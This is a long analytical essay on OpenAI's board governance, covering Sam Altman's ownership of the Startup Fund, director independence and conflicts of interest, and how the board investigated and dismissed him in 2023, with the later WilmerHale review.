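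Federal securities filings show that Altman was in charge of the fund. American funds that raise money privately file a notice, Form D, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The fund's notice of 24 May 2023 reported 14 investors and named Altman as "Manager of the General Partner", according to Non-GAAP Investing's newsletter article *OpenAI Startup Fund*. Axios, also working from federal filings, reported in February 2024 that Altman, rather than OpenAI or its nonprofit, legally owned the fund. He had raised the money from the outside investors and made the investment decisions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund*.

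Altman gave up ownership and control of the fund in March 2024, and the fund reported the change to the SEC on March 29. Ian Hathaway, a partner in the fund since 2021, took over. Quartz reported that the fund then had $325 million in gross assets, $150 million more than its commitments the year before. If that $150 million was all paper profit and the fund had ordinary terms, the general partner's 20% share of it would have been worth about $30 million. The directors therefore had good reason to ask about the fund's terms.

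One state filing contradicts the federal ones. On 3 April 2023 somebody sent California's Secretary of State papers that named Vespers Inc. as manager of the fund's general partner, with a Mr Vespers as chief executive. Non-GAAP Investing theorised from this that Vespers was a front for transactions Altman wanted to distance himself from. According to a summary of Business Insider's *A seemingly fake person was running OpenAI's $175 million startup fund* (2024), OpenAI said the papers were fabricated and that it knew nothing about them until a journalist asked in July 2023.

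OpenAI's explanation is much more likely. Vespers Inc. was formed on the day of the filing and soon changed its address to a flat in an affordable-housing block in Santa Ana. Non-GAAP Investing itself found a cluster of companies with similar addresses and directors' names, and thought one person was behind them. Many states do little to check who signs such papers. The general partner's entry was changed back to OpenAI's San Francisco address on 16 August, a few weeks after OpenAI says it heard about the problem. The Vespers papers are therefore no evidence that Altman handed control to anyone, though they could have confused a director who looked up the fund that summer.

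### How the outside directors found out

The account of how the board learned of the fund comes mainly from Keach Hagey's book. According to the summary in TBPN Digest (2025), a director overheard somebody mention the fund at a dinner party in the summer of 2023. Futurism's *Trial by Fire* adds that the director learned the fund was allegedly not paying out to its intended investors. Those were probably investors in OpenAI itself, who might have expected a share in a fund that benefited from the company's name. Both summaries rely on Hagey's book, so they count as one account, and Hagey did not always name her sources, who were insiders.

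OpenAI had announced the fund two years earlier, but the directors were surprised to learn that Altman owned it, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. In 2024, Toner said on The TED AI Show that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, even though he "constantly" claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in the company.

"The board" again has to mean the outside directors. Altman knew what he owned. He later said he held the position because nobody else on the executive team could, which suggests that other executives had discussed it. Brockman and Sutskever may well have known about it.

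Futurism describes "months of obfuscation" before the directors learned who the owner was. Nobody has published the dates of the directors' questions or the answers, but the exchange must have taken place between the summer and 17 November, when they dismissed Altman. Even a few weeks would have been a long time, because OpenAI's lawyers could have told them in one sentence who owned the general partner. Explaining who would receive the fees and profits might have taken a page or two of the fund's partnership agreement.

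A delay can happen without anyone hiding something. Part-time directors sometimes ask vague questions and wait until the next meeting to follow up. A director who began with a rumour about investors not getting their money might not have thought to ask about ownership. The directors' emails would show whether they asked plainly and how management replied.

They could also have found part of the answer themselves. The Form D naming Altman was on the SEC's public website from late May 2023, where anyone could find it by searching for the fund's name. But nothing in the name "OpenAI Startup Fund" would have given a director a reason to look. The form also does not show who receives a fund's profits. The outside directors depended on management for that information, and the nonprofit had no lawyer of its own to read the contracts for them.

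Some directors worried that Altman was using the fund "to skirt accountability from OpenAI's nonprofit governance structure", according to a New York Times report quoted by Non-GAAP Investing. The concern makes sense even if Altman never earned anything from the fund. If the nonprofit had owned the general partner, the board could have replaced the manager, read the fund's accounts and stopped investments it disliked. Because Altman owned it instead, the board apparently had none of those powers, even though the fund used OpenAI's name and offered access to its technology.

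This became a practical problem when the board dismissed Altman. Axios asked OpenAI whether he could have kept the fund if he had stayed fired, and whether any contract would have prevented it, but OpenAI did not answer. Unless such a contract existed, the board had no way to take the $175 million fund, which carried OpenAI's name, away from him when it fired him.

### What OpenAI's explanation covers

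OpenAI told Axios in February 2024 that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the easiest way to start quickly "due to our structure", and that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. In April it added that the arrangement had "involved no personal investment or financial interest from Sam", as Quartz reported.

At the trial, Altman said he had never received any money from the fund. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), he explained that he was the only person on the executive team without equity in OpenAI, and that anyone else in his position "would've caused adverse tax consequences". This fits with the earlier reason, since OpenAI's structure could easily have created the tax problem, but it does not explain why the nonprofit itself could not own the general partner. Charities face their own tax rules on business income, so there may be a good reason for that too, but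 neither Altman nor OpenAI seems to have given one publicly.

OpenAI has never really disputed that Altman was the legal owner. Its explanation is about why he was.

On control, OpenAI replied only that the arrangement was temporary. It lasted two years and eight months, from July 2021 to March 2024, which is long for a temporary arrangement. The last part of the delay is easy to excuse, because OpenAI told Axios that it wanted to establish a new board before it changed the fund. It seems to have done so, appointing new directors on 8 March 2024 and reporting the change of control three weeks later. The earlier two years are harder to explain, because nothing obvious stopped OpenAI from changing the ownership in 2022.

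In its 2025 court answer, OpenAI denied an allegation that Altman "controls" the fund and stands to profit from it. Altman had given up control a year earlier, so OpenAI could truthfully deny the allegation regardless of what was true in 2023.

OpenAI's explanation is most convincing on money. Altman denied under oath that he had received any, and Musk's lawyers, who had every reason to reveal a payment if they found one, are not known to have done so. However, fund managers usually earn most of their share years later, when the fund sells its investments, so Altman's denial does not rule out that he was entitled to money he had not yet received. OpenAI denied both when it said he had "no financial interest". The partnership agreement would show whether he was entitled to any money, but OpenAI has not published it.

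Control of the fund could be valuable to Altman even without a share of its profits. Whoever ran it decided which startups received money and early access to OpenAI's models, and someone who also invests in many companies personally gains influence and goodwill from making those decisions. The board therefore had good reason to want to know about this control, although it wasn't a financial interest in the usual sense and there is no evidence that Altman misused it.

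Toner's complaint was that Altman did not tell the directors, and the arguments about speed and tax don't address it. OpenAI denied in court that Altman had deliberately withheld key information about his holdings or lied about them. Its denial was a single word, as is normal at that stage of a lawsuit, and it supplied no email or board paper showing that anyone had informed the outside directors.

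Whether Altman had a legal duty to tell the outside directors about the fund depends partly on the same contracts. Conflict-of-interest policies usually ask directors to declare financial interests, so if he had none in the fund, he could have honestly left it off a yearly questionnaire. But he was also the chief executive. American law generally expects officers to give their board the information it needs, and it bars them from taking a business opportunity that belongs to the company unless the board knows and agrees. Holding a fund on OpenAI's behalf was probably lawful, but because the outside directors weren't told, they couldn't check that he was holding it on OpenAI's behalf.

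Altman may have thought of the fund as OpenAI's in all but name. Lawyers often put things in an executive's name for convenience, and people forget about such paperwork. That would explain the silence in 2021, but it explains the slow answers in the summer of 2023 much less well, because an innocent arrangement should have been easy to explain once a director had asked. The episode was mostly careless paperwork if Futurism exaggerated in saying the answers took "months", but if Futurism is right, the delay damaged the directors' trust more than the ownership itself did.

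### Whether Altman counted as an independent director

Toner's objection to the word "independent" raises the question of whether most of the board was independent. After May 2023, only three of the six directors were outsiders, so OpenAI could keep its promise of an independent majority only by counting an insider who held no equity as independent.

OpenAI's structure page in 2023 listed the three employee directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, separately from the three non-employees, but did not identify which directors it counted as independent. According to the page, Altman's only interest was through a Y Combinator fund that had made a small investment in OpenAI before he worked there full-time.

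Altman's testimony about the Startup Fund implies that he was the fourth independent director. If he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, then Brockman and Sutskever both had some, and neither could be that director. The next table shows how much depends on the definition of independence.

| Meaning of "independent" | Directors who qualify | Majority of six? |
|---|---|---|
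| Does not work for the company | D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | No, 3 of 6 |
| Holds no equity directly | D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner, Altman | Yes, 4 of 6 |
| Holds no equity directly or indirectly | D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | No, 3 of 6 |

OpenAI used a different standard on its 2022 tax return, which counted only the six outsiders as independent, not Altman. American stock exchanges also never treat a serving chief executive as independent, however few shares he owns, because supervising him is one of the independent directors' main jobs.

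It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its 2019 rule that only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes. Brockman and Sutskever both held stakes, which was within the rule if Altman's small, indirect Y Combinator interest did not count. If it did count, three of the six directors held stakes, and OpenAI was breaking its rule for the last five and a half months before his dismissal.

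The second reading is fair as far as money is concerned. Bloomberg Government reported that Altman confirmed the Y Combinator interest in court, but OpenAI had already disclosed it on its website, so it was hardly a secret from the directors. The Mendocino Voice reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged Altman for telling the US Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI without mentioning the indirect interest. In a later brief, Altman's lawyers called Molo's cross-examination "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew. "No equity" was a reasonable short answer about shares held in his own name, but Altman could easily have mentioned the indirect interest too.

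Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund did not change the number of independent directors, because the fund invested in other companies and gave him no equity in OpenAI. Under OpenAI's definition, he would still have counted as independent even if he had taken the usual fees and profits from the fund. Toner's criticism therefore applies more to the definition than to Altman's use of it. The definition excluded an employee with a few shares but not a chief executive with large investments in companies that did business with OpenAI.

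The bylaws of January 2016 are older than the capped-profit company, so they cannot have referred to equity in it. The directors may have added a rule about equity later. If they didn't, the independent majority was only a published policy, and breaking it would probably not have invalidated any of the board's votes. It would still have embarrassed OpenAI, which pointed to its independent directors as a protection for the public.

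Until Hurd left at the end of May, the outside directors were a majority on their own, whether or not OpenAI classified Altman as independent. After that, the promised independent majority depended on counting him, and within a few months the outside directors were asking about his fund. If they had decided that he was not independent, they could have used OpenAI's own policy to demand another outside director. There is no sign that anyone made this argument, which is a pity, because the insiders might have accepted it more easily than an argument about whose candidate was better.

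### Helion and Altman's other investments

Altman had a much larger personal stake in Helion, a company trying to generate electricity by nuclear fusion. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Molo questioned him at the trial about a holding of roughly a third of the company, worth about $1.6 billion. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) notes that Altman had also chaired Helion's board until recently.

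Zilis told the court that a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion had worried her. Altman and Brockman were both investors in Helion, which did not yet have a product to sell, and she said the idea "felt super out of left field" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She asked why OpenAI wanted to bet heavily on a speculative technology. If she asked this as a director, the proposal must have come up before she left the board in February 2023.

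Altman's interest in Helion was public, unlike his interest in the Startup Fund. Helion had announced in 2021 that he was leading its latest fundraising round. Brockman's investment was less well known. Zilis's complaint was about judgement, because two of the people who would normally assess the deal for OpenAI stood to gain from it.

Buying power from Helion also made ordinary business sense, because training and running AI models takes a great deal of electricity. Microsoft signed its own agreement to buy power from Helion in May 2023. A company can sensibly buy from a supplier its chief executive partly owns if people without a stake decide on the price and the risk.

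Altman testified that he had recused himself from transactions of this kind and left the decision to the boards of the companies involved, Lopatto and Field reported. If he and Brockman had both recused themselves on the six-member board, the outside directors would have had three of the four remaining votes, a clear majority they otherwise lacked. But recusal works only if the other directors know about every stake. It also starts only at the vote, and by then employees have often spent weeks on a proposal, knowing whose company it involves.

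Musk's complaint listed several more overlaps. It alleged that Altman had caused OpenAI to sign a $51 million deal in 2019 for chips from Rain AI, a company in which he held a significant interest, and that by March 2023 OpenAI had chosen Stripe, in which he and Brockman both held stakes, to process its payments. OpenAI denied both allegations. The complaint also said that Altman had invested in two hardware companies, Humane and Limitless, that planned to use OpenAI's software. OpenAI admitted that he had invested in them but denied the rest of what Musk said about them. At the trial, Musk's lawyers also brought up Cerebras, a chip startup, along with Stripe and Helion.

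OpenAI's denials are hard to interpret, because a defendant can deny a whole paragraph if one part of it is wrong. For example, OpenAI denied the paragraph about Helion, even though it included the publicly announced Microsoft agreement. OpenAI may have objected to the claim that Microsoft had "enriched" Altman, or to the claim that OpenAI was negotiating its own deal. The denials are therefore poor evidence that any particular investment did not exist. Musk's allegations are also poor evidence that Altman misused an investment.

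Some overlap between OpenAI's business and the businesses Altman had backed was inevitable, because he had spent years funding startups at Y Combinator and a fast-growing technology company will buy from, sell to or compete with many of them. Stripe handles payments for a large part of the industry, so OpenAI might well have chosen it under any chief executive.

Altman also kept raising money outside OpenAI. *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan* (Mathews, 2023) revealed that the university had put $75 million in 2023 into his new Hydrazine fund, which was separate from the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI responded in December that Altman was transparent with the board about his investments. The board then consisted of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, so the response is little evidence of what Toner and McCauley had known in the spring.

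With this many investments, the outside directors needed an up-to-date list of them and someone to compare it with OpenAI's contracts, as well as the secretary's yearly reminder. In 2023 they had to rely largely on Altman to tell them when one of his companies was involved. OpenAI later adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy.

### Other directors' conflicts and private arrangements

Zilis, like Altman, had ties that the other directors needed to know about. In November 2021, while she was on the board, she had twins with Musk, who had left the board after a struggle over control of OpenAI. Until July 2022, most or all of her fellow directors did not know that she had children with him.

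Her working relationship with Musk was known. In 2017 she had argued in emails for his plan to fold OpenAI into Tesla. Altman testified that he kept her on the board partly to stay on friendly terms with Musk, and said he also thought highly of her and valued her advice. He had reason to reconsider keeping her there in 2022, because she had indicated that Musk was playing a larger part in the children's lives than they first intended.

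Altman described keeping Zilis on the board as his own decision, but formally it was not. He and Brockman could have asked the whole board to discuss whether she should stay, or at least whether she should leave the room when it discussed Musk. Zilis should have raised the question herself when her twins were born, if not before.

Zilis has said that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk while she was a director. At the trial, a lawyer asked her about a text in which she had told Musk that OpenAI's Microsoft deal was not structured for maximum profit and that Microsoft was not in control. Robertson and colleagues reported that she could see the message but said the memory was "not in my neurons". If she sent it while on the board, it is hard to reconcile with her account, though the information was fairly harmless and close to what OpenAI was saying in public.

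D'Angelo's conflict over Poe was easier to see, because Quora had offered the chatbot platform to the public since early 2023. The two companies' products became more alike that autumn. In October Quora began paying people who built popular chatbots on Poe, and on 6 November OpenAI announced that ChatGPT users could build their own versions and offer them through a store. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman 11 days later, and some of Altman's supporters suggested that the new product was his reason.

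There is no good evidence that D'Angelo voted to remove Altman because of his stake in Poe. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had no stake in it and voted the same way. D'Angelo also kept his seat when Altman came back, and Altman would hardly have proposed that if he had believed the story. The conflict still mattered for ordinary business, because a director who hears about OpenAI's products before their release can adjust his own company's plans, even without meaning to. Nobody has explained publicly why D'Angelo's conflicts were acceptable when Hoffman's were not, or said whether D'Angelo stepped out of discussions about chatbots.

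When Altman became chief executive in early 2019, he, Brockman and Sutskever reportedly had an understanding that he would resign if the other two asked him to. This limited Altman's power rather than profiting him, and founders often make similar informal promises. But the bylaws gave the choice of chief executive to the board, and any outside director unaware of the understanding did not know that two of Altman's subordinates had a say in his future that the rest of the board lacked. The understanding would have been little use to Sutskever in 2023, because it also required Brockman, who resigned in protest when the board removed Altman.

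Accounts also conflict over how Karnofsky voted on a board decision in 2019. The board then had seven or eight members and needed only a majority, so one vote probably did not change the result. The minutes still had to be accurate, because a director who joined later, as Toner did in 2021, had few other ways to learn whether anyone had objected and why.

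## How directors investigated and acted in autumn 2023

The outside directors had learned of the Startup Fund and Microsoft's test in India by chance, the first through dinner-party talk and the second from an employee who spoke to McCauley after a meeting. In the autumn of 2023 they began deliberately gathering evidence about Altman. Two of his most senior colleagues, Sutskever and Murati, supplied most of the new evidence. Within a few weeks, the directors dismissed him without hearing his side. A law firm later spent three months reviewing what they had done.

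### How the inquiry began

Sutskever had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year. In his deposition on 1 October 2025, he said that "planning" was the wrong word, because the idea had not seemed feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. Then several directors left in quick succession, for reasons he could no longer remember. Bloomberg Government reported that he gave a similar timescale at the trial. His testimony is the most direct evidence that the empty seats helped bring about the dismissal, since they encouraged the one insider whose vote the outside directors needed.

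Toner testified that the decision began with a conversation in which Sutskever confided his concerns. She said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She has also said that by late October the four were seriously discussing whether to dismiss him. They therefore had about three weeks, perhaps somewhat more, to check what they were hearing.

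Sutskever was not an obvious ally for Toner. He had seldom dealt with her or McCauley that year. He thought her October paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her or asking her to leave. But according to Robertson and colleagues, Altman told him that another director had suggested Toner should resign, and that director, evidently McCauley, denied it. Sutskever had heard Altman's statement himself, so he did not need anyone else's screenshots as evidence of it.

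The outside directors asked Sutskever to support his complaints with evidence. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who asked something like whether he had screenshots, though all three may have asked together. The request was sensible, but it left Sutskever to collect the evidence for his own complaints when he already believed that the board should dismiss Altman. He would also vote on the outcome, and the outside directors could not ask him to stand aside because they had no majority without him.

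### The memos and the disappearing messages

Sutskever's memo on Altman was 52 pages long. He opened it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever built the case from many small incidents, with screenshots of messages. He told Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, that he had been "pretty careful" about what he included. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and they included texts between Altman and Brockman and a written review of Altman by Murati.

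Sutskever also wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman and sent it to the board. Much less is known about this second memo. When Sutskever gave his deposition, his lawyers had a copy but Musk's did not, and the two sides argued about whether Musk's team had ever asked for it.

Sutskever sent the Altman memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, in a disappearing email. He generally worried that the memos would leak. He left Altman out because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

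Disappearing messages help protect a source, but they make an investigation harder because directors who cannot go back to a document will struggle to compare it with what a witness tells them, or to show a lawyer exactly what they relied on. Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever about the Altman memo years later, so at least one copy survived. If none had, the nonprofit would have been in a weak position if it had needed to defend its decision in court.

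### What Sutskever did not check

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever for the source of each claim in the memo about Altman. She wanted to show that the dismissal was careless, and Sutskever's answers did much to support that impression.

| Claim in the memo | Sutskever's source | Someone who could have confirmed or denied it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misreported the legal view on a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo | Murati and her screenshots | Jason Kwon, whose view it was |
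| Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, repeating what Brad Lightcap, another executive, had told her | Lightcap, or anyone who had run Y Combinator |
| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Brockman |
| Altman had set Daniela Amodei and Murati against each other | Murati | Amodei, by then at Anthropic |
| Altman had subtly retaliated against Murati for her criticism | Murati's material | Diane Yoon, who had been present at meetings between them |
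| Altman had told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would run | Sutskever's own experience | Pachocki |

Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, Lightcap or Yoon about these claims, or asked Brockman about Stripe. When Eddy asked why, he said it had not occurred to him. He had "fully believed" what Murati told him.

The memo recommended that readers talk to two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and named another, Peter Welinder, as a witness. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had spoken to McGrew or Ryder, and as far as he knew, no director had spoken to Welinder. He did not recall discussing with the other directors whether to interview the people in the memo. The outside directors may have made calls he never heard about, but Toner's testimony does not suggest a large effort. According to Robertson and colleagues, she confirmed that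 the outside directors had not looked at Altman's or Brockman's personnel files.

The directors talked to Murati directly. In March, Isaac (2024), a New York Times reporter, wrote that she had approached the board with concerns about Altman's leadership in the weeks before the dismissal. Toner later testified that Murati's conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in their decision. Talking to Murati was better than relying on Sutskever's version. But she was also the source of most of the memo, so hearing the same stories from her did not independently confirm them.

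Murati's complaints about Altman's management predated the dismissal by more than a year. She set them out on 30 September 2022 in a document that she apparently gave to him. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes her as writing that "constant panic around our projects, people, goals, etc generates chaos and churn". She also asked him to bring his concerns to her directly so that she did not hear them from others. The document reads as though she wanted her boss to manage better. An outside director could reasonably have believed all of it and still thought that the remedy was a difficult conversation.

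Eddy also asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the Deployment Safety Board, and Sutskever did not know. He said that in 2023 he had thought he knew Altman's position on the review, but that his knowledge was second-hand. By the time of the deposition, he had concluded that such knowledge is useful but is "an invitation for further investigation".

Sutskever then said the whole process "was rushed", which he attributed to the board's inexperience in "board matters". He still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he said this, and he believed the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had some reason to be gentle with it. But he was criticising his own work as much as anyone's, since he had written the memo and had sat on the board for at least as long as any of the outside directors. He did not withdraw the memo's main accusation, and he confirmed that he had thought dismissal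 appropriate.

### Why the directors kept the inquiry secret

Toner gave much the same reason for the secrecy as Sutskever. She said in 2024 that if Altman had "any inkling" of a move against him, he would have done everything in his power to undermine the board before it could act. The directors had recent reason to think so, because they believed Altman had just tried to remove one of them by telling another something untrue.

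Altman's return five days after his dismissal shows that the directors were right about his influence, but it is weaker evidence that secrecy was the best response. The employees and investors who helped him return had heard nothing from the board until it acted, so they had little to go on besides their trust in him.

A full inquiry would have been very hard to keep secret. Lawyers would have needed access to the company's email and to dozens of its staff, nearly all of whom worked for Altman. The nonprofit had two employees and no lawyer of its own, and the outside directors were not often in the building. Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley there about as often as the board met, and said that Toner, who lived at least partly in Washington, did not attend every meeting in person. The outside directors knew few staff members they could question discreetly.

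The directors could still have made smaller checks. Murati could have shown them the original messages on her phone, including those before and after each screenshot. They could have talked to people who had left Y Combinator or OpenAI, who would not have risked their jobs by speaking, although some now worked for competitors. They could also have asked Altman at an ordinary meeting about two or three facts they already had documents on, without telling him what depended on his answers. Each of these checks carried some risk of alerting him, but would have taken less than three months.

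### How the board carried out the dismissal

On 16 November 2023, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed the document that ended Altman's employment. He and the public heard about it the next day. Field reports that the same document made Murati interim chief executive. The directors signed it before Altman or Brockman had a chance to answer the complaints. Toner testified that the directors had taken no input from Microsoft, other investors or customers.

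The directors had also misjudged how employees would react to Altman's firing. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Sutskever expected them to cheer, but he corrected this in his deposition, saying he had expected them not to "feel strongly either way". His misjudgment was serious for the board because he was the only one of the four directors who worked with employees every day. If the other three relied on anyone's sense of the mood inside the company, it was presumably his or Murati's.

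Toner told The Wall Street Journal a few weeks later that the aim of removing Altman had been to "strengthen OpenAI" and make it better able to achieve its mission. She also accused the company of an "intimidation tactic" intended to make her bring him back, according to Fortune (2023). The directors seem to have expected the company to carry on much as before under a new chief executive, and they prepared little for the possibility that it would not.

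The directors' plan for the first days depended heavily on Murati because employees knew her, she ran the technical work, and she knew better than almost anyone why the board had acted. But Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the directors could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". In Toner's view, legitimizing the decision had been Murati's own job.

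The line also points to a failure by the directors. Before they signed, they needed to know whether their new chief executive would tell the staff that her own evidence had helped persuade the directors. Either they had not asked her or they had misunderstood her answer.

Murati had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, Khaleej Times reported. She testified that they "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent about the dismissal. She said OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

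Her texts complicate this a little. Early on Monday 20 November she told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive, and she still hoped Nadella could help undo the decision. By then, at least, she had heard their case and was not persuaded. Her position was also awkward to explain, because she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman and then been the first to sign the letter demanding his return. But her criticism of the process does not depend only on her account, because Toner and Sutskever confirmed most of the underlying facts.

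The board's announcement of Altman's removal gave employees one phrase about candour and no example. On the Sunday the directors added that his "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but again gave no evidence. Murati told Nadella that she was not putting her name on that statement. The directors may have wanted to protect her and other sources, and lawyers usually advise saying little about why someone has lost a job. But the directors were asking employees to accept the loss of a successful chief executive on the word of people most of them barely knew.

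The directors had not settled on a permanent successor either. Over that weekend they discussed merging with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, would take over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the others were much more supportive, Toner most of all. He did not know which side had approached the other first. The talks ended very quickly over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Robertson and colleagues reported that Toner called the merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". That was a fair description on the Saturday, but the directors had few options by then because they had not arranged better ones before the Friday.

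Sutskever also described a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. As he remembered it, Toner replied that it would be consistent. A nonprofit that exists to benefit humanity might sometimes have to let its own company fail. Sutskever agreed that he could imagine extreme cases, but he did not think this was one. Toner's remark was unlikely to win over executives whose help the board needed that day. Sutskever signed the employees' letter soon afterwards. He told the court that he did so to try to save the company.

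### The WilmerHale review

The old board had not held an inquiry, but the agreement that brought Altman back led to one. The new board assigned Taylor and Summers to oversee it. They interviewed several law firms and chose two lawyers from WilmerHale, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, according to Altman and Taylor. The firm started on 8 December 2023 and finished in March 2024.

WilmerHale had resources that the outside directors had lacked. It reviewed documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, OpenAI executives and advisers to the old board. It looked at complaints the old board had received and others the firm found itself.

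OpenAI published a few paragraphs summarising WilmerHale's review, and parts of the summary favour the old directors. WilmerHale found that their announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted" their decision and reasons, and that they had acted within their broad discretion. It also found that they had believed removing Altman would ease the company's management problems and had not expected to destabilise the company. According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor told reporters that the review had also found that the board "acted in good faith".

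The summary is more critical of the directors' methods. It says they acted on a shortened timetable, without giving important stakeholders advance notice, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman an opportunity to respond. It also says that his conduct "did not mandate removal". A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even when nothing obliges it to, so those words, which Altman's supporters have relied on, do little to show that the dismissal was wrong.

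The summary attributes the dismissal to a "loss of trust" but does not say whether Altman misled the board or whether the directors had good reason to stop trusting him. WilmerHale examined the complaints and spoke to the people involved, so it must have formed some view on this. The summary does not say whether the firm thought Altman's statements about the Startup Fund or the safety reviews were false, careless or accurate.

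The summary also can't be checked against a full report. OpenAI has never published one, and later press reports said the lawyers had not written one. The summary mentions only that WilmerHale "briefed" Taylor and Summers several times. Law firms often report orally, partly because people suing the client might obtain a written report, and OpenAI had good reason to expect lawsuits. But with only oral briefings, directors who joined later have had to rely on what Taylor and Summers remembered or chose to pass on. Zilis told the court that she thought the firm had not shared with the public what really happened, and that she found this "more concerning than anything else" about the aftermath. However, she had left the board early in 2023, so she probably had little first-hand knowledge of the events.

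Taylor and Summers have defended the review as independent and thorough. They had not been on the old board or taken part in the quarrel. They hired an outside firm and, by OpenAI's account, gave it all the authority it needed. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, though he was too far removed from the review to judge its integrity. The new board was unanimous in its confidence in Altman. Its three members until that day included D'Angelo, one of the four people who had dismissed Altman, so he apparently accepted the result.

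Taylor and Summers's independence had limits, since Altman himself had proposed them as directors during the crisis. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about his conditions for coming back, which included replacing the old board and vetting the new one with Nadella's approval, according to California Insider. Altman was also running the company again while WilmerHale interviewed his staff about him. OpenAI did not announce an anonymous hotline for employee complaints until the day it announced the end of the review. Even an honest and capable law firm could have heard less from employees in those three months than if Altman had been on leave.

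### Whether the directors' concerns were well founded

The outside directors were right that they had received wrong or incomplete information on several specific points. They had seen the safety panel's papers themselves, OpenAI has since confirmed that Altman owned the Startup Fund, and McCauley knew what she had and had not said about Toner. Sutskever had never checked the memo's claim about Kwon, but Murati later supported it under oath, as Harrison Dupré reported. McCauley's testimony that the company had "a culture of lying" is a much broader claim, and she was not in the building enough to have seen much of it first-hand.

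Altman denies the accusation common to these incidents, testifying, "I was not trying to deceive the board." Nothing made public so far proves that he intended to deceive anyone. But a board can lose confidence in a chief executive without proving intent. If the directors could not rely on what he told them, they had a serious problem even if every error was innocent.

Sutskever heard the stories about Y Combinator and Stripe from Murati, who had heard the Y Combinator story from Lightcap. No first-hand witness is known to have confirmed either story under oath. Neither should have been in a file that a board used to decide two people's careers, at least not without a warning about where it came from.

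### Whether the board could establish the facts

The directors did best with facts they could check against a document or one another's memories. They could not check Murati's account of life among the executives this way, because that would have required interviewing people on several sides of each quarrel. For that part of the case, they relied on their trust in her and Sutskever. They may well have been right to trust them, but they could not present that trust as evidence to 700 employees.

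Once the directors were ready to act, the four who voted to dismiss Altman could instead have put him on leave and promised that outside lawyers would report within a fixed time. The board would then no longer have needed secrecy, Altman would have had a chance to reply, and Murati could have taken charge without having to defend a decision to fire him.

Putting Altman on leave while a law firm investigated might not have worked. He could have rallied his supporters while on leave, as he did after his dismissal, and the employees' letter came within three days, far sooner than any law firm could have reported. Microsoft might still have offered jobs to the staff. But employees who doubted the board could have waited for the findings, and the directors would have been asking them to trust an inquiry instead of a conclusion the board had already reached.

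## Whether time, information or independence was the main limit

The directors who dismissed Altman had little time and few colleagues, and for about a year they had learned important things late or by accident. Critics add that they asked too few questions, and sympathisers say they had formal authority over OpenAI but little practical power. All four explanations are partly true, but they apply to different events. Most of the known failures to inform the board happened when it had nine members, so later vacancies can't have caused them. Before November 2023, the outside directors' main problem was probably that nearly everything they knew about OpenAI came from the executives they supervised. After they dismissed Altman, their main problem was that employees and investors could make them reverse the decision.

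### Four explanations and the facts that fit them

Shortages of people and time do not seem to have been the board's main limit. If they had been, oversight should have become noticeably worse as directors left, and busy directors should have missed things disclosed in their own papers. The silence about ChatGPT, the wrong assurance about GPT-4's safety reviews and Microsoft's unreviewed test in India all date from late 2022, when OpenAI still had six outside directors. Altman had owned the Startup Fund since 2021. Nobody has produced a board paper that disclosed any of these things and that the directors overlooked, although OpenAI had good reason to look for one before the trial.

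A shortage of time is a much more plausible explanation for autumn 2023 than for earlier periods. Three outside directors with other commitments had a few weeks to assess complaints about the two top executives of a 700-person company. They also relied on Sutskever for their evidence and needed his vote for a majority.

If the main problem was instead a chief executive who withheld information, directors should have received wrong or partial answers and the corrections should have come from somebody else. That is roughly what happened with the GPT-4 reviews, the Indian test and the fund. The known errors also all made things easier for Altman, whereas honest mistakes should sometimes have made things harder for him. This pattern is weaker evidence against him than it seems, because directors would hardly have complained about the other kind of error, or even remembered it. An example would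 be Altman telling them that a feature was still under review when the panel had already approved it. A list of their grievances would therefore consist mostly of errors that helped him, even if all his mistakes were honest.

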